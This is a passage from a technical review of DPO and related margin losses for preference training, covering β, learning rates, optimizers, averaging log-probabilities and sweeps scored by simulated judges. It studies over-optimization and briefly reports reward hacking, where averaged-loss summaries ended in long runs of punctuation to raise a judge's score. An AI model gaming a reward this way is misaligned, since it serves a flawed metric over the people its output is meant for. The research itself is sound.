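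On UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs labelled by an AI model, one setting used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005. From the end of the first epoch, their validation losses, averaged over four seeds, stayed within about 0.005 of each other. But their KL divergences differed by a factor of 2.9 to 4.1, ending at 0.81 per token for the first setting and 0.28 for the second.

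The model that had drifted further also did worse on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' bias toward long answers, was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the other model. A developer watching only the loss would have had no reason to prefer either run. The gap in KL divergence depends on the data and model. It was about tenfold in a single-seed pair of runs on HelpSteer3 and six- to eightfold with a different 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, the loss curves did not coincide, but the KL divergences still differed by a factor of about two to three.

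Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the extra factor of β from the gradient, leaving −σ(−βρ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The stopping condition then gives a margin proportional to 1/β, with no dead zone and no peak. The minimizer does not change. Under SGD, the divided loss should train exactly like the ordinary one if its learning rate is multiplied by β. Kruzhilov compared the two on HelpSteer3 with eight paired seeds and found length-controlled win rates of 55.5% and 54.7%, a difference well within the noise. The division makes β easier to interpret, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to produce a better model.

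### What AdamW removes

Most developers train language models with AdamW rather than SGD. Like other versions of Adam, AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient size, which cancels a constant factor in the gradient such as β.

The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that a constant in the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default, outweighs them. Kruzhilov estimates that this happened at the start of training at a β of about 10⁻⁵ for one model and dataset and below 10⁻⁶ for another. By the same estimate, the threshold falls further as gradients grow. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models trained at β = 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference model, while one trained at 0.001 learned normally. In the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, β has almost no effect on the step size, which is probably why the effect went unnoticed for so long.

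AdamW does not change the other role of β. The factor σ(−βρ) still determines how quickly a pair loses influence as its margin grows, and how much weight badly ranked pairs get relative to well-ranked ones in the same batch. The loss still depends only on βρ, so its values are no more comparable across β than under SGD.

The learning rate still interacts with β. In the sweeps in *Apertus 1.5*, which used a version of DPO that averages over tokens, only the largest of four β values improved on the starting model at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and only the two largest did at half that rate. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), a study of training models to reason, also reports that a higher β made DPO more stable and often allowed higher learning rates, though it seemed to lower the best accuracy even after tuning the rate. If a larger β mainly meant larger steps, it would call for a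 lower learning rate, so in both studies β's restraint on the model appears to matter more than its effect on the scale of the gradient.

### The same sweep under other losses

For any margin loss f(βρ), the chain rule gives a slope of βf′(0) at ρ = 0. This is −β/2 for DPO, −β for the hinge and −2β for the squared loss (βρ − 1)². *BPO* (2024) lists the squared loss beside DPO and the hinge as (ρ − 1/(2β))², which has a slope of −1/β at ρ = 0, so lowering β makes the first updates larger. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses a form of the squared loss equivalent to (βρ − 1/2)², which has a slope of −β at the same point.

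Kruzhilov notes that IPO's slope is inverted but ran the sweeps only for DPO. Applying the same stopping rule to each loss formula gives the expected sweep results for the other losses, in the case of a single consistently labelled pair trained with SGD.

| Loss as printed | Slope at ρ = 0 | Too weak to move at or below | Largest final margin at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −β/2 | β = 2τ | β ≈ 4.6τ |
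| Hinge | −β | β = τ | just above τ |
| Squared, (βρ − 1)² | −2β | β = τ/2 | β = τ |
| Squared, (βρ − 1/2)² | −β | β = τ | β = 2τ |
| Squared, (ρ − 1/(2β))² | −1/β | no lower limit | ever smaller β |

With the τ from the HelpSteer3 runs, the drift under DPO would peak near β = 0.0028 and the drift under (βρ − 1)² near 0.0006. A grid that started at 0.001 would cover both sides of the peak for DPO but only the falling side for the squared loss. The drift under the loss in the last row has no peak. Its target margin and initial slope both grow as β shrinks, so a low β risks making the run unstable rather than stalling it.

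The step sizes can differ widely between losses. At β = 0.01, the initial slope has magnitude 0.005 for DPO and 100 for (ρ − 1/(2β))², which is 20,000 times as steep. At β = 1, the slopes differ only by a factor of two. Under SGD, no single learning rate could work for both losses across this range. A β sweep at a fixed learning rate would therefore change restraint and speed together, in the same direction for some losses and in opposite directions for others.

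AdamW cancels most of this as well, and the form of the squared loss then matters mainly through its target margin. Some difference can remain because many training programs clip gradients, capping the gradient's overall size before the optimizer uses it. At a small β, clipping could affect nearly every step under (ρ − 1/(2β))² and almost none under DPO. All clipped batches give the optimizer gradients of the same size, however wrong the model is about them.

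### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the log-probability of the whole response is the sum over its tokens. The margin in DPO's derivation uses these sums. Some implementations use the average per token instead, which changes the margin to

ρ_avg = (1/|y_w|) · log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (1/|y_l|) · log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

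where |y| is the number of tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, the averaged margin is 200 times smaller than the summed one, and multiplying β by 200 restores exactly the same loss. A β of 20 with averaging then restrains the model as much as a β of 0.1 without it.

When responses differ in length, changing β cannot undo the effect of averaging over tokens. Suppose the log-probability of a 100-token preferred response has fallen by 10 since training began, and that of a 20-token rejected response has fallen by 4. The summed margin is −6. Per token, the preferred response has lost 0.1 and the rejected one 0.2, so the averaged margin is +0.1. β scales the margin but cannot reverse its sign. Averaging therefore changes the input to every margin loss, and it can matter even if the choice of loss function does not.

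In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) give a derivation for averaging log-likelihoods over tokens. They replace the reference policy with one in which each response's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solve the usual reward problem for that policy, and convert the solution back. This gives the averaged margin for any f. They also point out that the paper introducing IPO tested it only on small problems without text, which left open whether to average, and that the Hugging Face implementation of IPO does average.

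Their experiment trained Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts, and a separate reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the results. They tried five values of β for each of four methods, all at one learning rate. When they averaged over tokens, the best β rose from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. These values, from their appendix, are a thirtyfold increase, though their main text calls it tenfold. The generated summaries were about 35 to 70 tokens long and the β values tested were about a factor of three apart, so a thirtyfold increase is close to what the change of scale alone would produce.

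In both versions, the best β for DPO was ten times the best β for IPO. Grinsztajn and colleagues write IPO's squared loss as (1/2 − βρ)², and for that form the minimizers in the previous section imply a ratio of about 5.5 when 90% of annotators agree and 9.4 when 99% do. Here a single reward model labelled every pair, which resembles near-unanimous annotators, so the tenfold gap looks much like a difference in scale between the two losses.

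At their best β, the averaged versions gained reward more slowly than the summed versions, rose higher for a time, and then settled at a similar level. Until late in training, they also earned more reward for summaries of the same length. Later they showed more reward hacking, such as summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation.

*Apertus 1.5* reports a larger and more recent test. Starting from one 8-billion-parameter model, its developers tried 60 combinations of β, learning rate and batch size for ordinary DPO and 22 combinations of β and learning rate for the averaged version. The best ordinary run, at β = 0.05, raised the mean score on 16 benchmarks by 4.1 points. The best averaged run, at β = 25, raised it by 5.5 points, and increasing β to 50 and 100 reduced the gain. The best β was thus 500 times larger with averaging, roughly the ratio to expect if responses were several hundred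 tokens long.

The gain of 1.4 points is larger than the half-point spread among the ten best ordinary runs, but the two searches differed. All the averaged runs used a batch size of 128, and the best ordinary run at that size gained 3.8 points. The best averaged run also used the highest learning rate in its grid, so averaging may be able to do better than this search showed. On AlpacaEval, the averaged run scored lower than the ordinary one, at 30.2% compared with 37.7%. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier released recipe that also used averaging, with further terms added to the averaged margin in the loss.

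### What a fair sweep requires

A fair sweep has to cover β, the learning rate and the stopping step for each loss, and it has to vary β and the learning rate together. Tuning one setting at a time takes fewer runs but can miss the best combination. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) first varied the learning rate at β = 0.2, then varied β at the best rate and found that 0.2 was best. That result may be right, but the procedure favoured it because the learning rate had already been tuned for β = 0.2. The chosen rate was also the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have worked better.

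In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO over grids of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win roughly 85% of direct comparisons. The best setting improved the starting model by 176 points, while the worst settings made it worse. Because settings can change results this much within a single loss, a difference between two losses means little if either one ran at a setting chosen for the other.

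Settings did not carry over reliably between datasets either. Mahadik and colleagues applied the best combination for one preference dataset to UltraFeedback. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it was still the best of the nine combinations they compared, but for the two largest models it was the worst. The search therefore has to be repeated for each model and dataset used to compare the losses.

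The grids for different losses should cover the same range of regularization strengths. To cover target margins from 1 to 100, for example, a developer would sweep β from 0.01 to 1 for (βρ − 1)² and from 0.005 to 0.5 for (ρ − 1/(2β))². With averaged log-probabilities, the developer would need to multiply both ranges by about the typical response length. Even a large study can use a grid that stops short of the optimum. In the main experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, the best overall β at every model size was 0.01, the lowest value they tried. They advise extending the range in such cases.

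Validation loss was a poor guide to the best settings. The settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.53 across all benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 the worst. For chat quality at the smallest model size, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst in the grid. Chat benchmarks and fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning also had different best learning rates at 4 billion parameters, so a comparison of margin losses needs a measure of quality chosen before the search. It also needs several seeds, at least for the best settings of each loss. Mahadik and colleagues used one seed per setting, so they couldn't measure how much of a small gap was due to chance.

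These experiments take a lot of compute. The DPO training runs alone, which cover one loss function, took about 8,450 hours on H100 graphics processors. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) kept the compute for comparing many methods manageable by using a grid of at least six β values and four learning rates. Short runs can reduce the compute further. In the main experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. This supports dropping weak settings early within one loss. Dropping a whole loss early would be riskier, because losses with different slopes approach their final margins at different speeds, and the one that is ahead after a third of the run may only have taken larger steps.

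## Sweeps scored by a simulated judge

Comparing losses at equal drift requires scoring hundreds of checkpoints, and human raters are too slow and expensive for that, so researchers use a simulated judge. They choose one model, treat its preferences as the truth, and use it both to label the training pairs and to score the trained models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in 2023 to study over-optimization in RLHF. Tang and colleagues adapted it to the six margin losses, and their sweep is the main evidence that the losses differ only in effective regularization.

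### The golden judge and the golden policy

Tang and colleagues studied summarization, using a public dataset of summary pairs that people had labelled. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on this task, which they call the golden preference model, using T5X, Google's framework for encoder-decoder language models. They then replaced the human labels with the model's labels and trained every policy in the experiment on those.

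The golden model compares summaries in pairs instead of scoring each one, so the experiment also needed a fixed opponent. Tang and colleagues trained this opponent, the "golden policy", with online IPO, in which the policy generates new pairs during training and the golden model judges them. Because the golden policy was trained directly on the golden model's judgments, an offline-trained model that won half its comparisons against it would be doing very well.

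They then trained much smaller policies with each loss, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100. Each run lasted 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00003, with an evaluation every 2,000 steps. Each β could therefore contribute up to 20 checkpoints per loss. The optimizer was Adafactor, which normalizes gradients much as Adam does, so β mainly limited the policy's drift and had little effect on step size.

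Tang and colleagues built the quality–KL plot by estimating each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference and its win rate against the golden policy, then plotting each checkpoint as one dot. For each loss, they pooled the dots from every β, both learning rates and all stages of training. The upper edge of the pooled dots approximates the quality–KL frontier. A dot at a moderate KL divergence might come from a small β early in training or a larger β near the end. The plot doesn't distinguish between these cases, so losses can be compared even when the same β affects them differently.

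### Similar curves at different values of β

The six clouds had similar shapes. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, which is consistent with over-optimization. All six peaked at about the same win rate and KL divergence. Tang and colleagues conclude that for any of these losses, some combination of β and stopping step will reach a given level of performance. The exponential loss looked slightly better, but they note that the difference might not be statistically significant.

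With the logistic loss, runs at β = 0.01 soon drifted far from the reference model and lost quality, while runs at β = 100 stayed so close to it that they never reached peak quality. On the plot, the dots for neighbouring values of β joined without a visible break, so a developer could, within limits, reach the same point by choosing a different β and stopping at a different step.

The losses did differ in which β worked best, with the squared and truncated quadratic losses peaking near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10. To find these values, Tang and colleagues estimated the peak win rate at each β as the 90th percentile over training, which is less sensitive to one lucky evaluation than the maximum. With 20 checkpoints, this is roughly the second- or third-best result. It also favours values of β at which quality stays high for several checkpoints over those with a brief early peak.

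At small β, the median KL divergence over training was nearly the same for all the losses. At large β, it was lowest for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher for the hinge loss, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

Tang and colleagues report the best β for the logistic loss somewhat inconsistently. Their breakdown by β puts it near 1 overall, but their comparison across losses puts it near 10. A broad, flat optimum between the two values could explain both readings. If the best value is really 1, though, the win rates no longer show that the logistic loss needs a higher β than the squared loss. The KL measurements are stronger evidence that the two losses restrain drift differently.

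### Curvature or tails

The theory gave two ways to predict the best β, from a loss's curvature at the starting point or from the margin at which it settles. The table compares both predictions with the results. The predicted values are relative to the squared loss, and the last column assumes that 99% of labels on similar pairs agree, which is plausible when one model labels everything.

| Loss | Best β found | KL at large β | Predicted by curvature | Predicted by settling margin |
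| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | about 1 | lowest | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | about 1 | lowest | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | about 10 | middle | none | 1.02 |
| Exponential | about 10 | highest | 1 | 2.3 |
| Logistic | about 10 | highest | 2 | 4.7 |
| Savage | about 10 | highest | 2 | 4.7 |

The exponential loss behaved like the logistic loss in both its best β and its drift, although its curvature would group it with the squared loss. This is evidence that the settling margin and the tail explain the losses' behaviour better than curvature does.

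The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the grid of β values was coarse. The reported optima are powers of ten. On a grid with that spacing, a loss whose true optimum is 4.7 times higher will usually appear to have an optimum ten times higher, and a loss whose true optimum is 2.3 times higher sometimes will too. The tenfold gap is therefore compatible with predictions well below ten, but it cannot confirm them.

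The hinge fits less well. Tang and colleagues had grouped it with the two quadratic losses as strongly regularized, and it behaved that way in their example with three responses, but in the language-model runs it drifted more than the quadratic losses and its best β was higher. This may be because its settling margin equals that of the squared loss on unanimous pairs but is five times as large where the majority is only 60%. A dataset with some ambiguous pairs would then put the hinge in the middle, even though a single careful judge labelled the data.

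Tang and colleagues attribute the lack of any difference between the losses at small β to the weak link between KL divergence and the penalty computed on the training pairs. A simpler possible explanation is that βρ stayed near zero for most of each run. Near zero, the six losses differ little except in slope, and Adafactor largely cancels differences in slope.

### Human labels and a PaLM 2 judge

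The second experiment used the same summarization task but kept the original human labels. Tang and colleagues prompted PaLM 2, a large Google language model, to choose the better of two summaries on 2,000 examples. This time they compared each policy with the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, so a policy that had learned nothing would win half the time.

Almost all the losses did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, with similar peak win rates. Quality fell more sharply when β was too large than when it was too small. Tang and colleagues also compared the six models' β = 0.1 checkpoints directly with one another and found that they mostly performed similarly. They conclude that choosing a suitable β matters more than choosing the loss.

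The direct comparison is a fairly weak test. A β of 0.1 worked reasonably for every loss but was not necessarily the best value for any of them. It also lies at the low end of the useful range, where the first experiment had already found little difference in drift. Two losses may be hard to tell apart at β = 0.1 because neither has reached the part of its curve where the shapes diverge. Comparing the best checkpoint from each loss would have tested the claim more directly.

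Calandriello and colleagues, an overlapping team, made that kind of comparison and found a gap. They also worked on summarization with PaLM 2 as judge, but they trained online. The policy generated new pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter preference model, fitted to human labels, estimated the probability that each response was better. They tried five regularization strengths from 0.1 to 10 for IPO, DPO and SLiC, training for 30,000 steps and saving a checkpoint every 2,000. They then repeated training with three seeds at the settings of each loss's best checkpoint.

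IPO's summaries beat DPO's in 60.8% of comparisons and SLiC's in 60.8%, while DPO and SLiC were level. The standard deviations across pairs of seeds were 3.8 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. IPO therefore did better at its tuned β, by a margin that variation between seeds does not easily explain. At weak regularization IPO and DPO scored very similarly, and IPO's score fell much faster as regularization grew, which matches the offline pattern. All the methods shared one learning rate, so the search may have suited IPO better than the others.

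Online training also changes the policy each loss converges to, because the pairs depend on the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two possible responses, online IPO and online DPO converge to different policies unless the responses are equally preferred. The proof assumes that both losses use the same regularization strength, τ. If a share p prefers the first of the two responses, IPO converges to a margin of (p − ½)/τ and DPO to log(p/(1 − p))/τ, so rescaling τ for one loss can remove the difference. But the required ratio depends on p, as in the offline case, so no single rescaling works for a whole dataset.

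### Why the best β moved

The best β was about 1 or 10 with golden labels and between 0.1 and 1 with human labels. The labels probably account for some of this difference. Kruzhilov shows that the β in DPO equals the coefficient on the KL penalty divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. The data can identify only this ratio. If annotators become noisier and the intended KL penalty stays the same, β has to fall.

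Suppose the golden model's labels on similar pairs agree 99% of the time and people's labels agree 75% of the time. The logistic loss then settles at a margin of 4.6/β on the golden model's labels and 1.1/β on people's, so reaching the same margin on human labels takes a β about four times smaller. For the squared loss, β has to be only about two times smaller. The best β should therefore fall for both losses on human labels, and fall further for the logistic loss, which brings the two best values closer together. The results fit this pattern, since the losses that peaked at β near 1 and near 10 in the first experiment peaked in the same range in the second.

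But if the earlier optimum for the logistic loss really was near 10, the shift was at least tenfold, which is more than this calculation gives. The argument also assumes that the ideal amount of drift was the same in both experiments. This may not hold, because a model trained on labels from its own judge should be able to drift further before quality falls, which would favour a lower β in the first experiment. The judge, the opponent and perhaps the length of training also changed. The appendix to *Generalized Preference Optimization* mentions runs of 200,000 steps, compared with 20,000 in the main text. If the human-label runs were the longer ones, they should have needed a higher β to contain the extra drift, so run length would not explain the fall in the best β.

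The best β is different again in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which sweeps online DPO from β = 0.1 down to 0.002 and scores the results with a separate gold judge. The smallest value gave the highest peak, 1,122 Elo points against 357 at β = 0.1. On the usual Elo scale, the better model would win about 99% of direct comparisons. The optimum may lie lower still, since the best value was at the edge of the grid. The sweep covers only DPO, but it suggests that the best β in one set-up may not be best in another. A tuning error of this size could outweigh any difference between losses.

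### How precise the comparison was

Tang and colleagues judged similarity from the plots. They did not define in advance how small a gap would count as no gap, and they report no formal test of equivalence. In the simulated-judge experiment, each win rate came from 256 prompts. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, the standard error is about three percentage points for one checkpoint and more than four for the difference between two. Using the same prompts for all models would reduce the second error somewhat, and a curve made of many checkpoints is less noisy than any single point. Still, the experiment could rule out large differences between the losses much more easily than the two- or three-point differences that developers often care about.

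The 256 prompts also came from the training set, so the curves show how well each policy summarized posts it had trained on. They don't show whether any loss generalized better to new posts. Using one judge's consistent labels also removes much of the labelling error that losses such as Savage might be expected to handle better.

The paper's appendix describes the policies as large T5X models but gives their size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. Calandriello and colleagues give the large T5X model 770 million, so 110 million looks like a mistake. The run length is also uncertain, as mentioned above, although the same appendix describes evaluations over a total of 20,000 steps. Neither the size inconsistency nor the uncertainty about run length changes the main pattern, but anyone reproducing the best β values would need to know the run length. Even the larger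 size is small by current standards, and both experiments used one kind of task with short outputs.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, the same group (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later applied the design to four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. For offline training, they varied β, the learning rate and the number of steps, and they computed each win rate from 2,048 prompts. On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, which extends the finding about over-optimization to more tasks. But IPO was the only margin loss they trained with, and they expected the others to behave alike because of the earlier results, so the study did not retest whether the losses are similar.

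The loss function might matter so little because separating preferred from rejected responses slightly better does not necessarily improve the generated text. All margin losses train the policy to classify pairs, but the follow-up found little correlation between how accurately an offline policy classified the training pairs and how often its own responses won. The source of the pairs did matter. Online training with one fixed set of hyperparameters reached higher win rates than the whole offline sweep at most levels of KL divergence, and higher peak win rates on every dataset.

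### A reward model as the truth at 8 and 70 billion parameters

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA ran a larger test with a known reward. They used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users. For each prompt, they sampled several responses and took the highest-scoring one as preferred and a random one as rejected. They chose a simulated judge partly because its reward rose clearly over training, while scores on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, fluctuated too much to separate one method from another.

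Their comparison includes DPO and two losses that use the size of the reward gap between the responses, Δr, as well as its sign. The first, RPO-bwd, is a logistic loss with soft labels. It treats the preferred response as better with probability σ(ηΔr), where η is a second tuned coefficient, and turns into DPO as η grows without limit. The second, RPO-sqloo, is a squared loss, which for two responses is

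(βρ − Δr)².

IPO has the same form with a constant in place of Δr. Sun and colleagues discuss IPO as a special case of their framework but did not train with it or with a hinge loss. The comparison between RPO-bwd and RPO-sqloo, which use the same information about each pair, therefore comes closest to testing the function's shape.

The table gives offline win rates against the starting model, with two responses per prompt.

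| Loss | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO-bwd | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO-sqloo | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

DPO and RPO-bwd were close, and the squared loss trailed RPO-bwd by 6 to 10 points. The 8B figures average three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of two points or less either way, so the gap at that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The 70B figures come from single runs. Sun and colleagues tuned the coefficients on separate prompts, trying β from 0.001 to 0.01 for RPO-bwd and from 0.003 to 0.1 for RPO-sqloo, and picked the best checkpoint of each run. They don't report the scores at each β, so we can't tell whether the squared loss reached its peak or was still improving at the edge of its range. All the offline runs of these two losses used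 a single learning rate.

The result still doesn't show that IPO would lose to DPO. In RPO-sqloo the target margin is Δr/β, so at the start of training the gradient on a pair's margin is proportional to the pair's reward gap. In RPO-bwd that gradient is bounded, because a probability can't exceed 1. The squared loss may have done badly here because it gave a few pairs with very large gaps too much influence. IPO doesn't have this problem, because its constant target gives every pair's margin the same initial gradient.

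Online runs with four responses per prompt suggest that tuning explains part of the gap between the losses. At 70B, where the learning rate was fixed, RPO-bwd won 85.7% of comparisons with the starting model on the chat prompts, against 78.5% for RPO-sqloo. RPO-bwd's reward also rose faster while its KL divergence grew more slowly, and several of the RPO-sqloo runs collapsed partway through. At 8B, where Sun and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, the gap shrank to 78.6% against 77.9%, though it was still about three points on the AlpacaEval prompts. Model size changed along with the tuning, so these runs can't fully separate the two effects. But the results are what one would expect if a shared learning rate had put the squared loss at a disadvantage.

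### Film reviews and a loss that starts uphill

The other study with a published β sweep is much smaller. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to propose new margin losses, trained a model with each, and fed the scores back to get better proposals. They then compared some of these losses with DPO and the hinge loss on a task with a known reward. A GPT-2 model continued the opening words of a film review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuation was.

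Lu and colleagues trained at nine values of β from 0.01 to 5, all at one learning rate, and plotted reward against KL divergence for the six values from 0.025 to 1. DiscoPOP, the new loss they favoured, did slightly better than DPO and the hinge at β = 0.05 and 0.1. They report no clear ranking between DPO and the hinge, and the plots do not include the squared loss. They also describe KL divergence as increasing at β = 0.5 and 1, the reverse of what stronger regularization should do, and do not explain why. The experiment adds little as a replication of the six-loss sweep.

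DiscoPOP is more useful as an example of a function that tuning does not easily tame. It blends the logistic and exponential losses, and the blend depends on the margin:

f(βρ) = (1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s · exp(−βρ), with s = σ(βρ/0.05).

Near βρ = 0, the weight shifts quickly from the logistic loss, which is about 0.69 there, to the exponential loss, which is 1, so the overall loss rises between about βρ = −0.12 and βρ = 0.07. Training begins at zero, where the slope is about +0.8, so the first updates push the margin down, towards the rejected response. Tang and colleagues had excluded such functions by requiring a negative slope at zero.

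How much harm this does depends on β. At β = 1, the uphill stretch covers margins from −0.12 to 0.07, and ordinary training noise can carry a pair across it. At β = 0.01, it covers margins from −12 to 7. Lu and colleagues found that the model trained with this value kept writing mostly negative reviews, and they suspect it was stuck in the dip on the left. At β = 2.5 and 5, training broke down because the loss suddenly spiked, which they attribute to a large gradient in the same region. GPT-4 had developed the loss function with β fixed at 0.05, and the function worked only within a limited range around that value.

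## Win rate against KL divergence on human preference data

In the golden-judge sweep, the same model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. Most developers train on one set of labels and score with a different judge, so a model can learn annotator quirks that do not raise its score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used this more common setup to plot win rate against KL divergence for DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO looked better than the other two, but much of its advantage may come from comparing the losses at equal β.

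### The Pythia sweep

The experiment used Pythia, a family of open research models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was summarizing Reddit posts, with about 92,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared as training data. After supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, each model was trained for one epoch with DPO, IPO or the normalized hinge at one of seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations of loss, size and β.

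GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts. Rafailov and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the two summaries because language model judges tend to favour one position. They estimated KL divergence on the same posts.

The search varied β and the stopping step, using four intermediate checkpoints per run. The learning rate was fixed at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The optimizer, RMSProp, divides each update by the recent gradient size, like Adam, so differences in the losses' slopes at the start of training should have had little effect, but one loss may still have suited this learning rate better than another.

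Rafailov and colleagues write IPO's loss as (βρ − 1)², which gives a target margin of 1/β. They built on the original DPO code. If that code used the convention with the extra factor of 1/2, IPO's actual target was 1/(2β), and IPO would have been regularized twice as strongly as the printed formula implies.

### Decline under every loss

Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a small β did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. At a batch size of 128, an epoch is about 720 steps, so these runs peaked near step 180, only 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up. Widely spaced checkpoints can easily miss such an early peak, so the best win rate at a small β may be higher than the plots show, especially for a loss that moves the model quickly at the start.

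Model size made a large difference. At the same β, the 1B model drifted much further from the reference model than the larger ones did. Its win rate began to decline almost at once and never reached theirs, whichever loss it used. The 6.9B model was the least prone to over-optimization.

DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β, and its win rate declined less. The difference was clearest at 6.9B, where IPO controlled KL divergence much better than at the smaller sizes and its win rate showed little or no decline.

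The theory's settling margins predict this grouping. If 75% of annotators agree on a pair, the margin settles at 1.10/β under the logistic loss, 1.00/β under the hinge loss and 0.50/β under the squared loss, so DPO and SLiC should behave alike and IPO should drift less. With near-unanimous labels, the hinge margin would instead settle close to the squared-loss margin, so DPO and SLiC may not behave alike on cleaner data.

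An appendix repeats part of the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Win rates judged by GPT-4 again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, so over-optimization is unlikely to be specific to Pythia or to summarization. The appendix covers only DPO and SLiC, so the evidence for IPO's advantage comes only from the Reddit task.

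Rafailov and colleagues also measured drift by the average fall in the log-probability of the preferred responses. The reference model had been trained on such responses, so this average approximates the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained model. Win rates plotted against its square root showed the same rise and fall, so the pattern does not depend on which direction of KL divergence is plotted. The win rate at first improved while the probability of the preferred responses fell, so a fall in that probability is not in itself a sign of failure.

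Under DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's margins ranked the pairs during training had little or no correlation with its win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship.

### The fitted curve

To summarize each cloud of points, Rafailov and colleagues fitted

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

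where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The formula comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who studied reinforcement learning against a learned reward model and measured quality with a separate gold reward. They found that the form of the curve depends on the method of optimization, so it was not obvious that a formula from reinforcement learning would fit offline losses. Rafailov and colleagues put GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold reward.

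The first term, ad, makes quality rise with drift. The second term grows faster and eventually lowers quality. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d* = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d*. If x = d/d*, the gain as a share of the peak gain is x(1 − log x). This expression contains neither a nor b, so all such curves have the same shape when rescaled this way.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
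| --- | --- |
| one tenth | 68% |
| one quarter | 85% |
| one half | 95% |
| equal | 100% |
| twice | 92% |
| four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Win rate changes little near its peak. A run can have half or twice the best KL divergence and still lose less than a tenth of the gain. Well past the peak, doubling the KL divergence lowers win rate a lot. So two losses that produce different KL divergences at the same β will have similar win rates near the peak and very different ones well past it, even if they follow the same curve.

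The formula has R(0) = 0, but the supervised model already wins some comparisons before preference training, so R makes sense as a gain over that starting win rate. The formula also falls without limit for large enough d, which a win rate can't do, so it is useful only within the range of the data.

This curve had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The curve and the quadratic in d would differ most far beyond the peak, so either few points lay that far out or they were too scattered to tell the two apart. The fit supports a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but not this particular formula, so estimates of how steeply the win rate declines for each loss are also uncertain.

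### Equal β and equal KL

IPO could be "less prone to over-optimization" than DPO in two senses. It might produce better summaries at the same KL divergence, which would be a real difference between the losses. Or it might have the same win rate as DPO at any given KL divergence but end training at a lower one, in which case raising DPO's β would work just as well.

The second possibility can produce a large difference on its own. With a 75% majority again, and both losses at their settling margins, DPO's margin is 2.2 times IPO's at equal β. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the log-ratios, so DPO's would be about 4.8 times as high. If both losses also share one fitted curve and the chosen β puts IPO exactly at the peak, DPO keeps only 47% of the gain. Multiplying DPO's β by 2.2 would remove the whole difference.

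The results at 1B fit a shared curve fairly well. IPO's runs reached a high enough KL divergence to over-optimize, and they did so almost immediately, like those of the other losses. IPO's squared loss evidently gives no protection against over-optimization once the KL divergence is high enough.

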